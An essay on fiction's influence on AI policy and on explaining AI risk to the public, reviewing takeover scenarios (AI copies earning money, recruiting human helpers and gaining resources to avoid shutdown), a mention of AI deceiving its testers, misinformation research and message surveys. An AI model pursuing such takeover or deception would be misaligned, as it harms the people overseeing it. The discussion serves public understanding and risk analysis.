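Reporters and historians have credited films with prompting two American presidents to make policy on computers. Fred Kaplan tells the earlier story in *Dark Territory* (2016). In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later, he asked his top general, John Vessey, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey answered a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

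*WarGames* seems to have prompted the question, but officials answered it. Specialists had warned about the weakness since the 1960s, and the film's writers consulted one of them, Willis Ware, while working on the script. The computer in the film is dangerous because it cannot tell a game from a real war. It is not omniscient, and at the end it has to learn from experience that nobody can win.

The Associated Press told a similar story about Joe Biden in October 2023, when he signed an executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which comes much closer to the all-knowing machine of popular belief. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

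Reed's wording suggests that the film added to a concern Biden already had. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and heard how software could imitate a voice from a few seconds of recording. Biden's staff had been working on AI policy before the film opened in July 2023, and that month the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. The order dealt largely with testing, security, fraud and discrimination, which someone can care about without believing in anything like the Entity.

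These two memorable cases cannot show how often fiction changes policy, because reporters rarely mention the films a president watched without then acting. The evidence is stronger for Reagan than for Biden, because Kaplan could trace a particular question to a particular directive, while Biden's order was probably coming anyway.

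## Explaining AI risk to people outside the field

People who explain AI risk to the public soon face the question "How would it do it?" A detailed answer, such as a machine that designs a virus and tricks a laboratory into making it, sounds like the plot of a film, but a general one, such as "it would find a way", sounds like magic.

Suppose a hostile machine had ten independent ways to take control, each with a 3% chance of working. The chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If someone describes one of the ten in detail, a listener who notices that it probably wouldn't work may dismiss the larger risk too.

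Detail can also make a story too convincing. Adding an event to a prediction can make it easier to picture, but never more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a possible break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters who were asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those who were asked about the break alone.

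### How explainers answer the question

The blogger Scott Alexander based his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) loosely on Bostrom's book. He wrote that a superintelligence might manipulate people better than any charming sociopath, or infect every computer in the world, including those that target nuclear weapons. He added that, "more outlandishly", it might discover a pattern of buzzes and hums that hypnotises anyone who hears it. He admitted this sounded "kind of silly", but thought nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions.

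A machine with some rented servers and a few human helpers could already be hard to switch off, so Alexander's argument doesn't depend on hypnotic sounds or control of every computer. His example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, is more useful. Nakamoto posted a design on an internet forum and became a multibillionaire, which shows that someone can acquire great wealth online without superhuman ability, although many other schemes have failed and such success is rare. The machine would need even less ability in Alexander's scenario about competition, in which twenty teams lock up their superintelligences but the twenty-first may be careless.

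Alexander also described faster progress than his argument needed. In his example, an AI starts out making a breakthrough in AI research every nine days, and each breakthrough makes it 10% faster. By late March it makes one every second. The arithmetic is roughly right, since the whole series takes about 100 days, but a breakthrough every second would leave no time to train a model or run an experiment. He presented this feedback loop only as a possibility.

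Yudkowsky and Soares answer readers' questions on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the site's *Resources for Chapter 6*, they leave "How could AI beat humanity in a fight?" to the printed book, but they discuss the technology at length online. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they argue that microscopic self-copying factories are possible because nature already has them, such as algae, which run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. They add that an engineer could improve on nature's designs, because evolution works only through small changes and so leaves poor designs in place, such as a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up again.

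This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such machines break the laws of physics, but it doesn't show how quickly a superintelligence could invent new machines. Yudkowsky and Soares treat speed as a separate question. They expect a superintelligence running on existing hardware to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and doubt that the need for experiments would hinder it much. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they suggest that it could replace many laboratory orders for test drugs with a single bacterium that makes them all. But someone would first have to design that bacterium and check that it worked.

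One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples shows how long engineering can take. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written could fit into a speck of dust. More than sixty years later, a two-terabyte memory card is larger than that speck and holds about one fifty-seventh as much. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI could do the engineering much faster.

The book's story ends with oceans boiling as they cool machines and with computers the size of stars. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* defends this as a best guess about what physics allows, but calls the particular technologies speculative and adds that it "doesn't actually matter" how close a superintelligence gets to the physical limits. By that account, the argument doesn't need the most spectacular part of the story. Yudkowsky had earlier offered "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic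 machines that copy themselves using sunlight, as a "lower bound" on what a hostile AI could do. The forum essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* examines whether they are a deadly threat or a dead end. Calling such a speculative invention a minimum encourages readers who doubt it to reject the whole argument.

An explainer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes every electronic device within a superintelligence's reach, from laboratory equipment to nuclear warning systems, as one of its "fingers or tentacles". Being connected to a device doesn't mean controlling it, but a superintelligence could be dangerous without controlling every device.

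In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He assumed an AI that could do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training it would take far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and find a place to operate safely. The argument does require the copies to work together against people, and Karnofsky set aside why they would want to.

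Sceptics can claim too much as well. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* treats the claim in its title as a myth. It questions the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that an AI will reach human-level intelligence in 2029 by passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in a text conversation that it is human. It reasonably objects that passing the test might not require human-level intelligence. This weakens Kurzweil's reason for choosing 2029, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is far away. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are disputed, so calling an early date a myth overstates what sceptics know.

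### Preventing false claims from spreading

*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) applies research on false beliefs about vaccines, climate change and politics to superintelligence. One of its examples is Steven Pinker's statement that he knew of no projects to build AGI and that the concept was "barely coherent". A survey had found 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's university.

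Baum thought preventing false beliefs was better than correcting them because of the continued influence effect. In early experiments, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that there were no such chemicals. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined the results of 32 studies and found that corrections reduce the influence of false information but don't eliminate it.

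There was much less research on prevention, and Baum had to be "a bit more creative" there, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper. He proposed educating people with large audiences, as climate scientists have done with television weather forecasters. Many AI researchers are in a similar position to the forecasters, because journalists ask them about superintelligence even though they specialise in something else.

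Baum also suggested damaging the reputations of people who spread false claims. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had sent some American state legislators letters warning them that fact-checkers could expose their false statements. Those legislators made fewer false statements than legislators who were not warned. But claims about superintelligence are harder to check because it doesn't exist, and Baum warned that professional contrarians may enjoy the criticism.

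Baum recommended that employees press their companies not to mislead the public, much as Google employees protested against a military AI project. He wanted journalists to cover open questions, such as how governments should regulate AI, instead of staging debates about settled facts. He had less hope for legal penalties. The US government's case against tobacco companies took ten years, and the companies had already deceived the public about cancer for decades before it began.

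Some of this advice is risky because Baum's definition of misinformation includes claims that are still in dispute but will later prove false. For example, Bostrom fears that an unsafe AI could learn to deceive its testers before they noticed the danger, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects the testers to notice first. Baum reasoned that at most one of them can be right about any given system, so one view must be misinformation. Nobody yet knows which, and damaging either man's reputation would discourage honest disagreement. Damaging reputations is better suited to errors of fact like Pinker's.

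### Warning people in advance

Baum also recommended inoculation, which means explaining what is wrong with a false claim before people encounter it. A teacher could warn students that films about AI usually leave out experiments and mistakes. Baum cited evidence that this works better than only giving people the correct information.

Later research gives inoculation qualified support. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported seven studies with almost 30,000 participants, in which short videos helped people recognise manipulative techniques such as false choices. In a test on YouTube, the improvement was only about five percentage points. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of games designed to inoculate players against fake news. They found that players had mostly become more likely to call any story false, including true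 ones. A general warning about "AI hype" could likewise make people distrust sound warnings about AI.

### Correcting false beliefs

The best-known worry about corrections is the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief. In a 2010 experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had not. Baum focused on a second version, in which people who hear "X is false" may later remember X and forget that it is false, especially if they are elderly or distracted. He therefore advised against messages of that form.

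Later experiments have mostly failed to find either version of the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and reported in 2019 that none backfired. In a 2017 experiment by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, corrections that repeated the false claim worked better than those that avoided it. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that backfire effects are rare and do not explain why false political beliefs last. Baum's advice to avoid saying "X is false" is therefore out of date, although a bare denial is still a poor correction. The benefit of a correction also fades, which is a larger problem than backfire.

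He had better evidence for recommending refutational text, which states a misconception, explains why it is wrong and gives the correct account. Science teachers have used it successfully, and later reviews found that it helps students learn. However, it takes more time and attention than a television interview allows.

Baum also wanted experts to reach a consensus where the evidence allows and tell the public about it, because doing so had increased belief in climate science. In 2024 a study of more than 10,000 people in 27 countries found that such messages slightly raised belief in climate change and worry about it, but not support for public action. AI experts have much less consensus to report than climate scientists do, though they could agree on simple facts, such as that companies are trying to build AGI.

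Baum's last strategy addresses people's reasons for not wanting to believe something. AI researchers may reject talk of superintelligence because they fear another "AI winter", a collapse in funding after inflated promises. He suggested praising their achievements before discussing the danger. He based this on experiments in which people accepted threatening information more readily after recalling how they had lived up to their own values. Later tests of this technique on political beliefs have had mixed results.

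### Tests of messages about AI risk

Campaign groups have tested which messages about AI people find most compelling. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

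This method ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked one might still persuade people. Headlines about catastrophe did raise concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, for example. Trippenbach and colleagues partly blame the low score on people's tendency to become defensive when reminded of death. That explanation is doubtful, because a large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce a central finding behind it. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that films have given people familiar images of an AI takeover but made it seem like a matter for superheroes. The researchers work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and their results favour the strategy they recommend.

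The research firm Engagious tested longer arguments in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and the danger no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

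The participants also began to mention *2001*, *The Terminator* and other science fiction. Engagious suggests this was partly because the new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood. The comparison evidently didn't stop them from taking the danger seriously. But the firm had changed several parts of the script at once, so it can't be sure how much the attack contributed. It published no sample sizes and named no sponsor, and its stated aim was to find a persuasive case for safety rules.

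Participants in the first round supported six proposed policies, including government tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates of those policies may therefore not need to convince people that humanity could die out.

Support for a policy also depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, which corresponds to a simple random sample of about 540 people. In the survey, 57% of voters preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred a ban when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. The institute campaigns for safeguards, so this result suits its position, and the 19-point difference shows how much a sponsor can influence an answer by choosing the options.

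Academic researchers have less stake in a particular result. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned different messages to 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. The experiment did not concern catastrophic risk, but it shows that optimistic messages can influence policy views too.

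### Rewriting a common claim

"A superintelligence would analyse everything in seconds and outwit us" is short and memorable, but parts of it are wrong. A more accurate version would be:

"An AI could be much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking and still make mistakes. It could read more text in a few days than a person could in a million years, though it would need experiments to learn some things. If it had a goal we didn't want, it might gain money, computers and human helpers before we noticed or agreed on how to stop it. Good security and early testing would make it harder for the AI to do this."

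| Original | Rewritten | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "A superintelligence" | An AI much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking | Listeners disagree about what "superintelligence" means, and these abilities matter most in a conflict |
| "would" | "could" and "might" | Nobody knows whether such a system will exist or what it will do |
| "analyse everything" | Read a very large amount of text | Much information is private or unrecorded, and reading is not the same as understanding |
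| "in seconds" | "in a few days" | This is the result for 200,000 current chips, and it is still far beyond human ability |
| "outwit us" | Gain resources before people notice or agree how to stop it | The danger doesn't require the machine to foresee every human move |
| Nothing about goals | "If it had a goal we didn't want" | Ability alone doesn't make a machine hostile |
| Nothing about limits or defences | Mistakes, experiments, security and testing | Listeners learn that the machine is fallible and that resistance isn't pointless |

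The new version is much longer, but for a brief interview it could be shortened to "An AI could be wrong about many things and still be better than us at achieving its goals." This leaves out the reasons but doesn't claim anything impossible.

A listener who asks for more detail needs a concrete example. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do and estimating how long it would need. The same method works for a cyberattack. Suppose a skilled person needs 40 hours to search a company's network for weaknesses, and an AI works ten times faster and runs as 1,000 copies. The copies could search 1,000 networks in four hours. These numbers are invented, but they give a sceptic specific assumptions to dispute, which the claim that an AI "would find a way" does not.

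### The case for and against vivid stories

Many people find the idea of a war with AI comical, as Karnofsky noted, and a careful list of conditions may never get their attention. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a disagreement over tactics among people worried about AI. Some favour moderate language that keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes the public is tired of cautious, focus-group-tested messages and might respond to a blunt one. Yudkowsky and Soares take the blunt approach in their book, although they present its story as only one example of how disaster might happen.

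A vivid story can also convey how much is at stake, which is one reason they give for their ending. But a story can be vivid without invented technology. In the Engagious groups, the vivid example was a real attack that participants could understand. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced the public because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone knew about Hiroshima.

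The main drawback of vivid simplification is that people may judge the argument by its weakest detail. Someone who learns that a hypnotic hum is unlikely, or that self-copying factories would take decades to develop, may conclude that the rest of the case is equally weak. Details also become outdated quickly. Those Alexander chose in 2016 made AI look weaker than it turned out to be. He wrote that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test, and in one of his illustrative timelines computers would be only as intelligent as chimpanzees in 2035. An editor later had to add that GPT-4 outscored most people on the bar exam.

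People can also lose trust in a communicator whose predictions fail. The closest evidence comes from weather warnings. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before possible frost. Frequent false alarms made them less willing to follow the advice, though small differences in their number had little effect. Participants made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost. This suggests that someone who calls a disaster 20% likely by a certain date will lose less trust if it doesn't happen than someone who calls it certain. The comparison is loose, because the participants could check each forecast the next morning, while people who hear a warning about superintelligence may wait decades to learn whether it was right.
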